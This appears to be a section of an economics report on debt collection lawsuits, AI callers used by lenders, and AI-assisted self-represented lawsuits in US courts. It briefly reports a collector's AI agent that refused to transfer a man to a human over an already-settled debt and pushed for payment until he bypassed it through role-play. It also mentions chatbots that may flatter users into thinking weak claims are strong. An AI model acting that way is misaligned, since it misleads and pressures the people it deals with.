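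If the borrower ignores the lawsuit, the court can enter a default judgment, and the creditor can then take money from the borrower's wages or bank account. In Massachusetts the judgment also earns 12% interest a year, which adds $240 a year to a $2,000 debt.

Default judgments ended 56% of Massachusetts debt cases in 2025, according to GBH News (2026), and about 40% of those in St. Louis County, Missouri, according to Hoodline (2026). Research by the Pew Charitable Trusts, a nonprofit, puts the share around 70% in some places, according to The Journalist's Resource. Even fewer people formally respond than these rates suggest. In Oregon, fewer than 4% of people sued over a debt file an answer, according to the Debt Collection Lab, a research project at Princeton University. Some of the unanswered cases presumably end in a settlement or dismissal instead.

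Some defendants never receive the court papers. Of the four jurisdictions compared in Debt Collection Lab's *How State Policies Affect Court Judgments in Debt Collection Lawsuits*, only New Haven County, Connecticut, makes the plaintiff verify the defendant's address. Other defendants don't recognize the debt buyer's name, are afraid, or can't leave work. Many states require a formal written answer before setting a hearing, and some charge hundreds of dollars to file it. A person who owes $800 may reasonably decide that answering isn't worth it. Lawyers could help, but Debt Collection Lab's *One-Sided Litigation* found that 95% to 99% of California defendants had none.

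The plaintiffs, by contrast, sue routinely. US creditors filed up to 4.7 million debt suits in 2022, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Surge to Pre-Pandemic Highs* (2025), and filings have risen since. Ten companies filed 80% of Connecticut's debt cases in 2024. One debt buyer, LVNV Funding, filed 23% of 2025 debt cases in the four states with data, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026).

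### What default does to a weak claim

Default judgments change what a lawsuit is worth. Suppose a firm sues over a $2,000 debt, and suing costs $200. As in the earlier examples, if the borrower fights, the strong claim has a 40% chance of winning and the weak claim has a 5% chance. If 56% of borrowers lose by default and the rest fight, the weak claim wins 58% of the time (56% plus 5% of the remaining 44%).

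| Expected judgment on a $2,000 debt | Strong claim | Weak claim |
|---|---|---|
| Every borrower fights | $800 | $100 |
| 56% of borrowers default | $1,472 | $1,164 |

The weak claim wasn't worth suing over when every borrower fought, but with default judgments it is worth nearly 80% as much as the strong one. The firm won't collect everything it wins, because some borrowers have nothing to take. But even if it collected only half, the weak claim would bring in $582 for a $200 lawsuit. The firm doesn't rely on borrowers settling to avoid the cost of a defense, as defendants do in Rosenberg and Shavell's model of nuisance suits.

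Most people sued over a debt probably do owe something, so many default judgments are right, but nobody checks them. Connecticut has required fuller evidence from debt plaintiffs since 2011. The Journalist's Resource describes a check of 88 randomly chosen suits by debt buyers in 2021 and 2022. None met all the requirements, yet most ended in a default judgment.

Borrowers who don't answer a collection lawsuit also give up legal defenses they may not know about. In an application to the New Jersey Courts, consumers argue that certain loans LVNV is collecting are void because companies in the chain of lenders and buyers had no license. A related appeal is pending before the state's supreme court.

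### A Chinese lender's experiment with AI callers

The best evidence on pressure from machines comes from Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025). *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* studies a large online consumer lender in China. The lender had about 10 million active users, most of them under 30, and charged most borrowers 24% a year, the legal maximum. The study covers more than 22 million late debts that entered collection from April 2021 through November 2022.

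The lender messages borrowers on the first day after a missed payment and starts calling on the second. Its AI caller has a synthetic voice that people easily recognize as a machine's. It confirms the borrower's name, states the overdue amount and asks for payment within two hours. It sorts the reply into one of seven categories, such as a request for more time or a claim to have paid already, and responds from a script. If the borrower asks for an extension, it gives them until the end of the day at the latest. It also warns of more calls, a worse credit record and late fees.

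Two features of the lender's system allow a fair comparison of its AI and human callers. The first is a cutoff at 300 yuan (about $42) of remaining principal. The lender permanently assigned nearly all repeat late payers at or below the cutoff to the AI caller, while human callers took over larger debts by the sixth day. Someone who owes 299 yuan is much like someone who owes 301, so a jump in repayment at the cutoff should reflect who was calling.

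The second is a deliberate experiment. Each month the lender randomly selected 10% of the larger debts owed by people who were late for the second time. Human callers handled half of these debts throughout. The AI caller handled the other half on days 2 to 5, and humans took over on day 6.

Choi and colleagues measured the money collected as a share of the overdue amount, counting later payments as worth slightly less.

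| Days after the missed payment | AI permanently, small debts: shortfall against humans | AI for four days, then humans: shortfall against humans throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 points | 9 points |
| 30 | 9 points | 0.8 points |
| 360 | 5 points | 0.7 points |

The 4-point figure understates the early difference, because the AI caller also handled about 80% of the debts just above the cutoff for the first two days. In the random experiment, the AI caller's shortfall reached 12 points by day 5, when humans had collected about 50% of the overdue money and the AI caller about 38%. The shortfall fell to 2 points by day 10, after humans had taken over, but never disappeared.

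The 0.7-point shortfall is small, about 8 yuan (just over a dollar) on the average overdue payment of 1,128 yuan. Still, it is surprising that 355 days of human calls didn't make up for four days of machine calls. Borrowers the AI had called were also 2.3 points more likely to miss their next monthly payment and 1.3 points more likely to miss the twelfth.

The study had no comparison group of borrowers who weren't called, so it measures how much worse the AI caller did than human callers, but doesn't measure how much either kind of call added to what borrowers would have paid anyway. Choi and colleagues found that the AI caller did nearly as well as humans with borrowers who had good credit scores, who may have needed only a reminder. Its long-run shortfall was largest among borrowers with poor scores.

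### Why people paid less

About the same share of AI and human calls ended within 10 seconds. But on the first call a borrower answered, AI conversations lasted 28 seconds on average, and human conversations lasted 31 seconds longer after adjusting for the time of day.

The lender's callers try to get a spoken promise to pay, which is a small commitment of the kind Schelling described. About 44% of borrowers made one to the AI caller, 21 percentage points fewer than to a human. Those who promised the AI caller were also 20 points less likely to have paid by the end of the day than those who promised a human. Part of the gap in promises arises because human callers could count a promise to pay the next day and the AI caller couldn't, but that can't explain why borrowers broke more of their promises to the AI caller.

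Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel little moral duty toward a machine and less shame at breaking a promise to one. *Personal Communication in an Automated World* (2025) is consistent with this. Late borrowers who spoke with a randomly assigned bank employee were more likely to catch up on payments than those who didn't, and the likeability of the employee's voice affected whether borrowers paid.

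Human callers also applied more pressure. On day 2 they phoned each borrower 29% more often than the AI caller did, but Choi and colleagues estimate that the longer gaps between the AI's calls explain only 1.7 points of its 8.8-point shortfall. Humans were also quicker to phone the two "emergency contacts" each borrower had named, often a parent or colleague. From April 2022 the lender banned such calls before day 5. The AI caller's shortfall through day 4 fell from 13.3 points to 9.4 after the ban, so pressure through these contacts was part of the human advantage but not most of it.

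Debt collection calls that threaten to expose borrowers may backfire. According to *Angry Borrowers* (2021), the threat can make borrowers more likely to pay, but actual exposure damages their reputation, and some consider it unfair. The lender therefore benefits most from the threat before carrying it out.

To see whether any weak first call does lasting harm, Choi and colleagues looked at borrowers whose first call came on a weekend or from an inexperienced human. Both groups paid 1 to 2 points less on the first day, but the gap closed within days. But these callers were still much better than the AI, so the comparison can't prove that the machine itself caused the lasting damage.

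### Newer callers, weaker evidence

These callers date from 2021 and 2022, before current language models. They sorted every reply into seven categories, so they couldn't follow an unusual story the way callers using today's models can. Better software might close much of the gap. But the lender upgraded its AI caller five times during the study, and even the most successful series of upgrades hardly changed the total collected. It raised collections through day 5 by 3 points, but humans then collected less on day 6 because the borrowers who were easier to collect from had already paid.

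If borrowers hold back because they know they are talking to a machine, making the machine more fluent may not help. Choi and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which an AI caller offering an attractive loan sold as much as skilled salespeople when it didn't disclose that it was an AI. Disclosing this at the start of the call cut its sales by 80%.

The newer figures on actual payments come from companies that sell the technology. Nutun, a South African debt collector, built an AI caller named Zoey on existing language models. Cline (2026) reports in *AI debt collector rakes in R10m per month* that Zoey made more than 1.8 million calls in a month and collected almost 7 million rand, or about 3.90 rand per call. Nutun estimated 90,000 calls and 230 hours of talk for a single day, or about nine seconds per call, so most calls probably reached nobody.

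*Nutun eyes global deployment of AI debt collector* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that by September the company said people and AI together got results 20% to 50% better than either alone. That contradicts the Chinese experiment, in which starting with AI was slightly worse than using humans throughout. Nutun may be right, since its software is newer and it gives people the complex conversations. But it has described no control group, and the borrowers who reach both a machine and a person may just be the ones who answer the phone.

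Nutun also says that customers know Zoey is a bot and feel more comfortable promising it payment because doing so is less embarrassing. An experiment in *AI in Debt Collection* (Goetze, Clajus and Stricker, 2026) supports the claim about embarrassment. In 11 European countries, 3,514 people read a phone conversation with either a human or an AI assistant about an unpaid invoice. Both versions ended in the same installment plan.

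| Estimated chance that a reader would… | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| feel stigmatized | 19% | 11% |
| see the process as fair | 90% | 87% |
| find the assistant empathetic | 79% | 75% |
| want to return the favor | 72% | 69% |

Most of these differences are small. The readers didn't need to have any debts, and one of the questions about returning a favor was whether they would write a review. Two of the three researchers work for PAIR Finance, a collection firm. Less shame may make people more willing to stay on the line, but it could also work against the collector, because shame may be part of what makes a promise to a human hard to break.

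Other recent work evaluates the conversation rather than whether borrowers pay. *Everyone is unique* (2026) describes DebtGPT, an agent trained both to recover money and to treat borrowers well. Another language model scored how pleasant the sample dialogues were, and nearly three-quarters of its scores were close to those of human raters. These scores are useful for building an agent, but they don't measure how real borrowers who also have rent to pay would respond.

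### Choosing whom to call

An algorithm can also help human callers collect debts by choosing whom they phone. In June 2020, a Dutch collection agency randomly divided 7,839 borrowers into two groups. Collection officers decided whom to call in one group, and an algorithm decided in the other. The same people made the calls to both groups. The algorithm's group repaid at a higher rate and received fewer calls, according to Zhou (2024), in *Algorithmic Decisions in Debt Collection*. The public summary doesn't give the size of either effect.

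The algorithm learned much from the notes collectors had typed after earlier calls, which helped predict who would repay and gave clues about what was stopping the others. Boltz (2024), in *Law Review (Economics)*, highlights another finding, that warning borrowers about the consequences of not paying had little effect on repayment. If so, collectors gain more from knowing whom to call than from sounding threatening.

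Nutun combines the two approaches. Its system predicts how likely a customer is to pay and how much they can afford, and adjusts Zoey's tone during the call. The company has also changed Zoey's "harshness," which improved the net result in parts of its portfolio and did less well in others. A collector that can run such trials on 1.8 million calls a month will soon learn which tone works on whom, while the borrower has no similar information about the collector.

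### Wrong calls and the rules on calling

Contacting more people also produces more mistakes. According to Futurism's summary of a Wired report, a collector's AI agent phoned a Seattle man about a $266 dispute with a former landlord that he had already settled. The agent refused to connect him to a person and asked whether he wanted to pay by card or bank transfer. After he steered it into an absurd role-play, it transferred him to a human, who confirmed that he owed nothing. A human collector could have had the same wrong record, since debts often change hands as spreadsheets, but would probably have been easier to correct.

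Altur, which supplies AI callers, places more than 2.5 million debt calls a month. If only 1% of them concerned debts already paid, it would be making more than 25,000 wrong demands a month.

In the US, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act already requires callers to get the recipient's consent before using an artificial or prerecorded voice, except in emergencies and some exempt cases. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) restated this rule in a draft order in September 2026. The agency counts AI voices as artificial, according to MS Law Group's *FCC Makes It Official*. A lender can ask for consent in the loan paperwork, though, so the rule probably protects strangers more than borrowers.

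The FCC has postponed a rule that would make it easier to withdraw consent to automated calls and texts. Under the rule, a request to stop one type of message would also apply to the company's automated calls and texts on unrelated matters. The rule is now due to take effect on January 31, 2027, according to the National Law Review.

A separate federal rule, Regulation F, bars debt collectors from trying to call someone more than seven times in seven days about one debt, according to Domu's *5 Best Debt Recovery Voice AI Solutions*. The Chinese lender's human callers phoned each borrower about six times on the first day, which would leave a US collector only one more attempt that week. After nearly a year, the lender's AI caller was still phoning almost twice a day, nearly double the US limit. The limit removes much of the advantage of an AI that can keep calling the same person without tiring,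 although the collector can still phone every borrower it has.

Software may follow such rules more consistently than people do, but someone has to write them down correctly. Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn (2026), in *Following the Flow the Law Requires*, trained a small language model on 2,506 conversations so that it could follow collection procedures it had never seen. Such procedures require the agent, for example, to confirm that it has reached the debtor before mentioning the debt. The researchers found 11 defects when they audited the specification.

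In 2025, consumers filed 4,534 suits alleging violations of the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, according to JD Supra's *December 2025 Litigation Update*. Creditors file millions of suits each year, roughly a thousand for each of these.

### Borrowers with their own agents

Collectors have also begun to receive calls from AI agents acting for borrowers. Prodigal's *Your agents are talking to bots. They just don't know it yet* reports thousands of these calls in a few months. In one, the agent passed the identity check, asked for both a lump-sum settlement and a monthly plan on a credit card account, thanked the human collector and hung up after seven minutes. Staff noticed the pattern only because dozens of calls used nearly the same words.

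These agents collect information but don't yet dispute debts or make counteroffers. The information is valuable because a collector knows what discounts it can offer and the borrower usually doesn't. Suppose someone owes $1,000 on each of two cards and has $900. If one collector would accept $450 and the other $800, the borrower can clear the first debt and start a payment plan on the second. Without knowing both offers, the borrower might spend nearly everything on the first collector to call.

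Prodigal, which sells software to debt collectors, now offers to flag suspected bots so that staff can follow different rules, such as asking a supervisor before revealing an offer. Its comparison of human and machine voices is based on two calls and has no figures on whether the borrowers paid less.

These agents can help only people who are already dealing with a debt, so they do nothing for someone who never learned of a lawsuit. A chatbot can explain a summons and draft the written answer for far less than a lawyer would charge, but the borrower still has to open the envelope, pay any filing fee and meet the deadline.

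### Why weak pressure can still pay

An AI caller that collects less than a human can still earn the lender more if it costs much less. In the Chinese study, the difference between what AI and human callers collected on the smallest debts, after subtracting callers' salaries, became statistically insignificant after about eight months. On larger debts, weighted by size, using AI first still left the lender slightly worse off after a year. These figures exclude the costs of recruiting and managing more than 2,000 callers and of developing the software.

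Whether a human or a machine collects more profitably depends on the size of the debt. Suppose a human collector recovers 50% of a debt and costs $8 in paid time, while an AI caller recovers 45% and costs 50 cents. On a $1,000 debt, the human brings in $492 after costs and the machine $449.50. Below $150, the machine brings in more. On a $10 debt, the human loses $3 and the machine makes $4, so only the machine is worth using. Cheap calls therefore lead collectors to pursue people they used to leave alone. Many of these people do owe the money, but it also becomes profitable to make wrong demands for as little as $10.

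Borrowers made fewer promises to a machine than to human callers and kept fewer of them, which gives some support to the view that people discount threats that cost nothing to send. But the AI caller collected three-quarters as much as humans by day 5. The credibility of a large debt buyer's threat to sue also doesn't depend on how its calls sound, because the company has a public record of suing.

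The lawsuits fit the view that low-cost demands are profitable because they exploit people who can't answer, at least where the claim is weak. Help with answering would reach only some of these people. Courts could also check each claim before entering a default judgment, which would require nothing from borrowers. The Los Angeles Superior Court is testing AI for this with Stanford researchers. In preliminary results, reviews with AI had 53% fewer errors and took 33% less time than staff reviews without it, according to Pew. If such a check stopped nine in ten weak claims from winning by default, the weak claim on the $2,000 debt would be worth $156, less than the $200 it costs to sue.

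## Does cheaper filing bring more cases, and can courts absorb them?

Debt buyers could sue thousands of people long before chatbots, because they file nearly the same complaint every time. A person with a single grievance had to write a complaint from scratch or pay a lawyer. If AI has cut the cost of suing (Cp) for such people, they should be filing more lawsuits, and US federal court records are detailed enough to check this.

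### More people are suing without a lawyer

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since fiscal year 2005. They left out prisoners' cases and mass litigation, such as suits by thousands of people over the same product. For almost two decades, at least one side had no lawyer in about 11% of cases. That share began to rise in fiscal year 2024, which started in October 2023.

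| Fiscal year | Cases with a self-represented party | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022 (average) | 23,210 | about 11% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% |

Self-represented plaintiffs account for nearly all of the rise. Their cases roughly doubled, from an average of 19,705 a year in 2015–2022 to 39,167 in 2025, while cases in which only the defendant had no lawyer fell from 4,650 to 3,896. The number of cases with lawyers on both sides did not fall, so most of the new plaintiffs probably would not have sued otherwise. Some, though, may have replaced a lawyer with a chatbot while lawyers took on other clients in their place.

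The rise is concentrated in the kinds of cases that people already often brought without a lawyer. Before 2022, 51% of cases in one large civil rights category and 31% of foreclosure cases involved a self-represented party, compared with 3% of patent cases. When Shah and Levy split all the categories in two by this measure, they found that the self-represented share rose sharply in the half where it was already high and barely moved in the other half. One would expect this pattern if AI helps people write a complaint but can't replace the expert witnesses that a patent case needs. In all but six states, there were more self-represented cases in 2025 than in any year before 2023, so a change in one court's rules can't explain the increase.

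Cohen-Sasson reached almost the same figures from 2.8 million filings. The share of cases with a self-represented plaintiff averaged 11.33% before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and 16.94% afterward. Its growth increased from less than 0.1 percentage points a year to about three points a year, and it reached 22.3% in the last quarter of fiscal 2025. The share hardly changed in intellectual property cases and fell in immigration and Social Security cases.

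### Is AI the cause?

Neither study has a comparison group, because everyone got access to the same chatbots at about the same time. Shah and Levy say they can't identify a causal effect and claim only that the trend is hard to explain without AI. They are less careful in their conclusion, where they call the increase "technology-driven."

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that the data don't establish that AI caused the rise in filings. It notes that filings began to rise in 2021, after a dip in the pandemic, while household debt was also growing. People who fall behind on their debts get sued and can't afford lawyers. The paper also blames the federal government's retreat from enforcing the law. By October 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or reversed 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division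 had lost an estimated 70% of its lawyers. As a result, people may now be filing lawsuits that the government would once have brought on their behalf.

The debt argument doesn't fit the data well, because debtors who get sued are defendants, and the number of self-represented defendants fell. Debt could still lead people to sue lenders, for example over errors in their credit records. The enforcement argument is stronger, since the largest annual jump came in fiscal 2025 and civil rights cases rose a great deal. But the share had already risen three points in fiscal 2024, which ended four months before the new administration took office. Weaker enforcement could explain part of the 2025 increase, though not how the rise began.

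The two sides also disagree about the Great Recession of 2007–2009. Shah and Levy describe the share as steady through it, while Georgetown Law reads their data as showing a rise from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012. If Georgetown Law is right, an economic downturn alone can raise the share by about four points, which is most of the recent change. Cohen-Sasson's data show almost no trend from 2008 to 2022 overall, but that doesn't rule out a temporary rise.

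### How many complaints involve AI

The text of the complaints provides more direct evidence. Shah and Levy took 200 federal complaints from each year from 2019 through 2026, 1,600 in total, and ran them through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It flagged 1% of the complaints from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18% from early 2026.

Georgetown Law objects that the accuracy test Shah and Levy cite for Pangram didn't cover legal writing, and that AI detectors often wrongly flag the work of non-native English speakers. Pangram's record on older complaints weakens this objection. It flagged only one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, when almost nobody could have used a chatbot, so it rarely mistakes a human's legal writing for a machine's. It may still miss AI text that someone has reworded. Georgetown Law also incorrectly describes all 1,600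 complaints as the work of people without lawyers. The archive they came from contains mostly lawyers' cases, so the 18% may understate how often AI text appears in federal complaints generally.

These estimates can depend heavily on the detection software. In a Stanford study published in November 2026, one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*. Legal writing is full of stock phrases, which give a detector less evidence to work with.

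The Stanford researchers dealt with this by collecting filings that almost certainly involved AI, because judges had found citations to invented cases in them. They measured how many new complaints resembled these filings more than complaints from before ChatGPT. In a simplified version of the calculation, suppose a detector flags 5% of the pre-ChatGPT complaints and 80% of the filings with invented cases. If it flags 35% of this year's complaints, about 40% of this year's complaints probably involved AI, because (35 − 5)/(80 − 5) = 0.4. Changing the detector's sensitivity would change all three percentages but should give a similar answer.

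Stanford researchers estimate that the share of Santa Clara complaints with signs of AI rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports a similar share for San Francisco and notes that the figures exclude debt collection suits. Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) reports that the Santa Clara share rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026 among self-represented people and was about a third among lawyers. The method may miss careful users, since people who submit invented cases are presumably careless. Stanford HAI calls its estimates conservative.

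These figures strongly suggest that AI contributed to the increase in federal filings. But they don't show how many of these people would have sued anyway, using a library book instead of a chatbot.

### Are the new cases weaker?

If suing gets cheaper, people should bring claims that were not worth suing over before, and some will be weak. Shah and Levy studied the outcomes of self-represented cases that ended within 180 days. Judges dismissed about 60% of them before AI and 63% after. Settlements rose from about 20% to 23%, and outright losses fell from 19% to 13%. Outright wins stayed below 1%, although winning usually takes longer than 180 days. The number of cases doubled while the mix of outcomes hardly changed, so the average case does not seem to have become much weaker.

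Cohen-Sasson compared complaints from the same period with and without signs of AI. The measure of those signs combined how much sentence length varies, how often words that chatbots favor appear, and how varied the vocabulary is. Complaints that scored high on all three together cited more law, with a median of 6.0 citations per 1,000 words against 4.4 for the others. But judges dismissed them at a rate 7.5 percentage points higher, and 48% of them ended before the defendant had to answer, compared with 39% of the others. Plaintiffs won 3 of the 47 flagged cases that reached a clear judgment and 28 of the 333 others, a difference that could easily be chance.

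The two studies are compatible. The flagged complaints made up about 18% of those in Cohen-Sasson's comparison, so a dismissal rate 7.5 percentage points higher among them would raise the overall rate by only about 1.3 points, which would be hard to detect in Shah and Levy's study.

Cohen-Sasson offers three explanations for the higher dismissal rate. A chatbot may add citations without improving the facts, and federal judges look mainly at whether the facts make a claim plausible. People may also file weaker claims because filing takes less effort. Finally, a chatbot that agrees with its users may persuade them that a poor claim is good, which would produce the overconfident claimants in Bar-Gill's model. The study's data can't separate these explanations. The study also covers only cases that have ended, so it overrepresents those that judges dismissed quickly.

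In 79% of the flagged complaints, the plaintiff's name had not appeared before in the sample, compared with 70% of the other complaints. The new plaintiffs don't seem to be especially poor. The share of self-represented plaintiffs whom courts excused from paying the filing fee, now $405, fell from 42% to 36%. AI reduces the work of writing a complaint but doesn't lower the fee, which may be why people who can pay it responded more.

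### The courts have kept up so far

Self-represented cases did not take longer to resolve as their number grew. About the same share ended within 180 days in 2023–2025 as in 2015–2019, and Shah and Levy found the same for 90 days and one year. By mid-2025, courts were resolving about 4,000 of these cases per quarter within 180 days, twice as many as before AI.

But the cases involve more work. Shah and Levy matched them to 46 million docket entries, which record things like motions, responses, orders and hearing dates. By the second quarter of 2025, a typical court received 158% more entries from the first 180 days of self-represented cases than it had before AI, because there were about 87% more cases and 38% more entries per case.

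| Entries per case in the first 180 days | Before AI | April–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All self-represented cases | 16.9 | 23.3 |
| Types of case that people often bring alone | 16.4 | 24.3 |
| Types of case that usually need a lawyer | 19.0 | 19.2 |
| Cases with lawyers on both sides | 18.2 | 22.5 |

The 23% increase in the last row adds a lot of work for courts because lawyers handle most cases. Suppose a court used to get 100 cases, 11 of them with a self-represented party. At these averages, those 11 cases produced about 190 entries and the other 89 about 1,620. By mid-2025, the court would have about 21 self-represented cases with 480 entries, and the 89 cases with lawyers would have about 2,000. Total entries would have grown by 37%, with more than half of the growth coming from cases with lawyers. Georgetown Law criticizes the study for treating people without lawyers as the source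 of the courts' troubles, and this arithmetic gives that criticism some support.

Longer files on both sides fit the prediction that everyone will do more work. Shah and Levy don't think one side is reacting to the other, because the increase appeared on both sides at once. But in the contest model, both sides also write more as soon as pages become cheaper to produce, so the timing doesn't rule out a race.

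Courts have not slowed down, although the same view implies that they should. One reason may be that judges dismiss most self-represented cases early, which takes less time than a trial. It may also be too soon to see a slowdown, because the figures for time to resolution stop with cases filed in mid-2025, when the self-represented share was still climbing. Courts might also be keeping up by giving each case less attention, but nobody has measured this. Congress sets the number of federal judges and last increased it substantially in 1990.

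State courts may be less able than federal courts to absorb more cases. They hear over 90% of US cases, and their filing fees are typically about half the federal fee. Shah and Levy expect a larger effect there, but no comparable study of state filings exists yet.

### When Britain made filing expensive

Britain's employment tribunals, which hear disputes between workers and employers, were free to use until July 2013, when the government introduced fees. According to Eurofound, the fees were £390 for simple claims, such as unpaid wages, and £1,200 for claims such as unfair dismissal or discrimination. The worker paid part of the fee to file and the larger part before a hearing. Employers' organizations welcomed the fees because they expected them to discourage weak claims.

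Personnel Today (2017) reports that claims by individuals fell by 66% in the first year and stayed near that level. *Vexatious Claims* (Adams and Prassl, 2017) puts the fall at nearly 80%, a figure that seems to include claims by groups of workers. The fall was much larger than the government had expected.

The claims that workers still filed after the fees began were not stronger. In 2012/13, the last full year without fees, 11% of claims succeeded at a hearing and 7% failed. By the end of 2015, 6% succeeded and 6% failed, according to the Law Gazette, so workers' success rate at hearings fell from about 61% to 50%. Acas, a free conciliation service that workers have had to contact before filing since 2014, may have settled some of the strongest claims first, which complicates the comparison. Still, the figures don't support the idea that the fees screened out bad claims.

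In the settlement model, a fee may deter a stronger claim but not a weaker one if the stronger claim is for less money. A worker with a 40% chance of recovering £500 in unpaid wages would pay a £390 fee and could expect £356 on average, a loss of £34. This assumes that an employer who lost also had to repay the fee (40% of £890). On the same assumption, a worker with a 10% chance of winning £20,000 for unfair dismissal would pay £1,200 and could expect £2,120, a gain of £920.

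The Ministry of Justice's *Review of the introduction of fees in the Employment Tribunals* (2017) defended the fees. They brought in about £9 million a year, and more people were using the conciliation service Acas than had previously used conciliation and the tribunals combined. Up to 48% of the people who contacted Acas avoided the need for a tribunal claim, and up to another 34% went on to file one. The remaining 18% or so did neither. The ministry estimated that 3,000 to 8,000 people had dropped their disputes, saying they could not afford the fee. It suggested that some of them could have paid by cutting non-essential spending, and concluded that fees had discouraged people from suing but had not prevented them.

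The UK Supreme Court disagreed in July 2017, in a case brought by the trade union UNISON. According to Employment Cases Update's *R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor [2017] UKSC 51* (2017), the fall in claims was "so sharp, so substantial, and so sustained" that a significant number of people must have found the fees unaffordable. Fees have to be affordable in practice, not just in theory. The court unanimously held that the fees had been unlawful from the start because they interfered with the right of access to justice, according to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2017).

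Part of the judgment describes how the possibility of a tribunal claim affects bargaining between workers and employers. Littleton Chambers' *Supreme Court holds Employment Tribunal Fees Order unlawful* quotes the court as saying that Parliament never expected every breach of workers' rights to end in a claim. It still matters that a worker could bring one, because an employer who knows that a £500 claim would cost the worker £390 has little reason to pay it.

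After the ruling, claims rose again quickly. Workers filed 9,252 individual claims in the first three months of 2018, according to Hynes (2018), compared with about 4,300 a quarter while the fees applied. If claims had stayed 66% below their pre-fee level until the ruling, the 2018 figure is probably about three-quarters of that level. The tribunals were badly prepared because the government had not been replacing salaried judges who retired.

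The British episode makes it more plausible that AI caused much of the American increase, since it shows that people respond strongly to the cost of suing. But it doesn't prove this, because people may count the effort a chatbot saves less exactly than a fee they must pay on a particular day.

### How courts have responded

Courts have mostly responded by punishing invented citations. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a worldwide list of cases in which courts have sanctioned people for errors generated by AI. OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reports that the list had more than 1,200 entries by April 2026, about 800 of them from US courts. On one day, Charlotin received ten new cases from ten courts. A federal court ordered a lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs, which may be the largest penalty so far.

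Most penalties are much smaller. A Los Angeles judge fined a lawyer for the insurer State Farm $999.99 over AI hallucinations, one cent below the amount that would have required a report to the state bar, according to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*. The case also shows that defendants' lawyers make these mistakes.

Sanctions probably deter few people. Federal courts now receive about 248,000 civil cases a year, by Shah and Levy's count. If 18% of the complaints contain AI-generated text, that is about 45,000 a year. Even if all 800 US sanctions had been for these complaints in a single year, fewer than 2% of the complaints would have led to a sanction. The real share must be far lower, because the 800 sanctions cover several years and every kind of court and document.

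Judges have little time for this policing. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that the extra work comes during a shortage of federal judges that had already created backlogs. Software could do some of the checking. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* distinguishes five kinds of citation error. A database lookup can catch a case that doesn't exist or has the wrong name. Catching a wrong page number, a misquotation or a real case that doesn't support the argument requires the text of the decision.

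Limiting the number of filings is harder. Federal courts can't turn cases away wholesale, and restrictions on vexatious litigants apply only to people who have already sued repeatedly. These restrictions would miss most of the complaints Cohen-Sasson flagged, since about four in five came from apparent newcomers. Most federal district courts require lawyers to certify whether they used AI, but that doesn't reduce how much the courts have to read. Shah and Levy suggest sending simple cases to magistrate judges or to a new lower court that would rely heavily on AI.

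Judges' own use of AI has also spread, although the rules lag behind. Interim guidance bars federal judges from drafting opinions with AI, according to Shah and Levy. But more than 60% of them have used AI at least once, according to Saxena's (2026) report from a Stanford conference, *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*. Speakers there described state judges who use AI to manage more than 100 cases on some mornings.

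The best evidence that AI can help courts comes from checking default judgments. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted a default judgment. In 4% of them, a major defect should have prevented any judgment, and in another 10% the court should have awarded less. An AI assistant helped reviewers most with legal requirements that involve a lot of document searching, cutting errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34%. The Stanford team also plans trials of AI error checks in Los Angeles eviction cases (Stanford University, *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court*, 2026).

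Time savings of a third would roughly offset the 37% rise in total entries, because a court that spends 66% as long on each entry and handles 137% as many spends about 90% as much time as before. The savings would not be enough if the work more than doubled, as it has for self-represented cases in federal court. These estimates also assume that judges could save as much time on a contested case as on a default judgment, which is unlikely.

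### Has the threat of judgment become stronger?

Defendants' lawyers report more cases and more work. *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* (Lee, 2026) reports that lawyers for mortgage servicers, the companies that collect loan payments, describe a wave of homeowners' suits with invented citations and arguments that courts have already rejected. In Law360's *First Steps For Companies Facing AI-Assisted Pro Se Suits*, defense lawyers advise companies to assess every AI-assisted suit early and consistently to control costs. These lawyers earn money from the problem they describe, but the docket figures support their claim that cases have increased.

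A threat to sue is credible when the claimant is willing to file and the lawsuit is likely to cost the recipient something. Claimants have become more willing to file. Far more people without lawyers now do so, which suggests that many claims that once carried no credible threat of a lawsuit now carry one.

Self-represented plaintiffs are no more likely to win than before, but defendants have more filings to answer. Among these plaintiffs' cases that end within 180 days, settlements outnumber outright wins by more than 20 to one, so nearly all the money they collect early on comes from defendants who would rather pay than continue. About 900 self-represented cases a quarter now settle in that time, up from about 390. Some of these settlements compensate people with valid claims, and others are companies' payments to end nuisance suits. The amounts would help to tell them apart, but they are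 usually confidential.

These figures also give mixed support to the view that recipients stop believing threats that are free to send. That view predicts more lawsuits, and fairly strong ones. More people are suing, but their cases look about as strong as before. If recipients had stopped believing letters in general, lawyers' clients would also need to sue more often, but the number of cases brought by lawyers has hardly changed.

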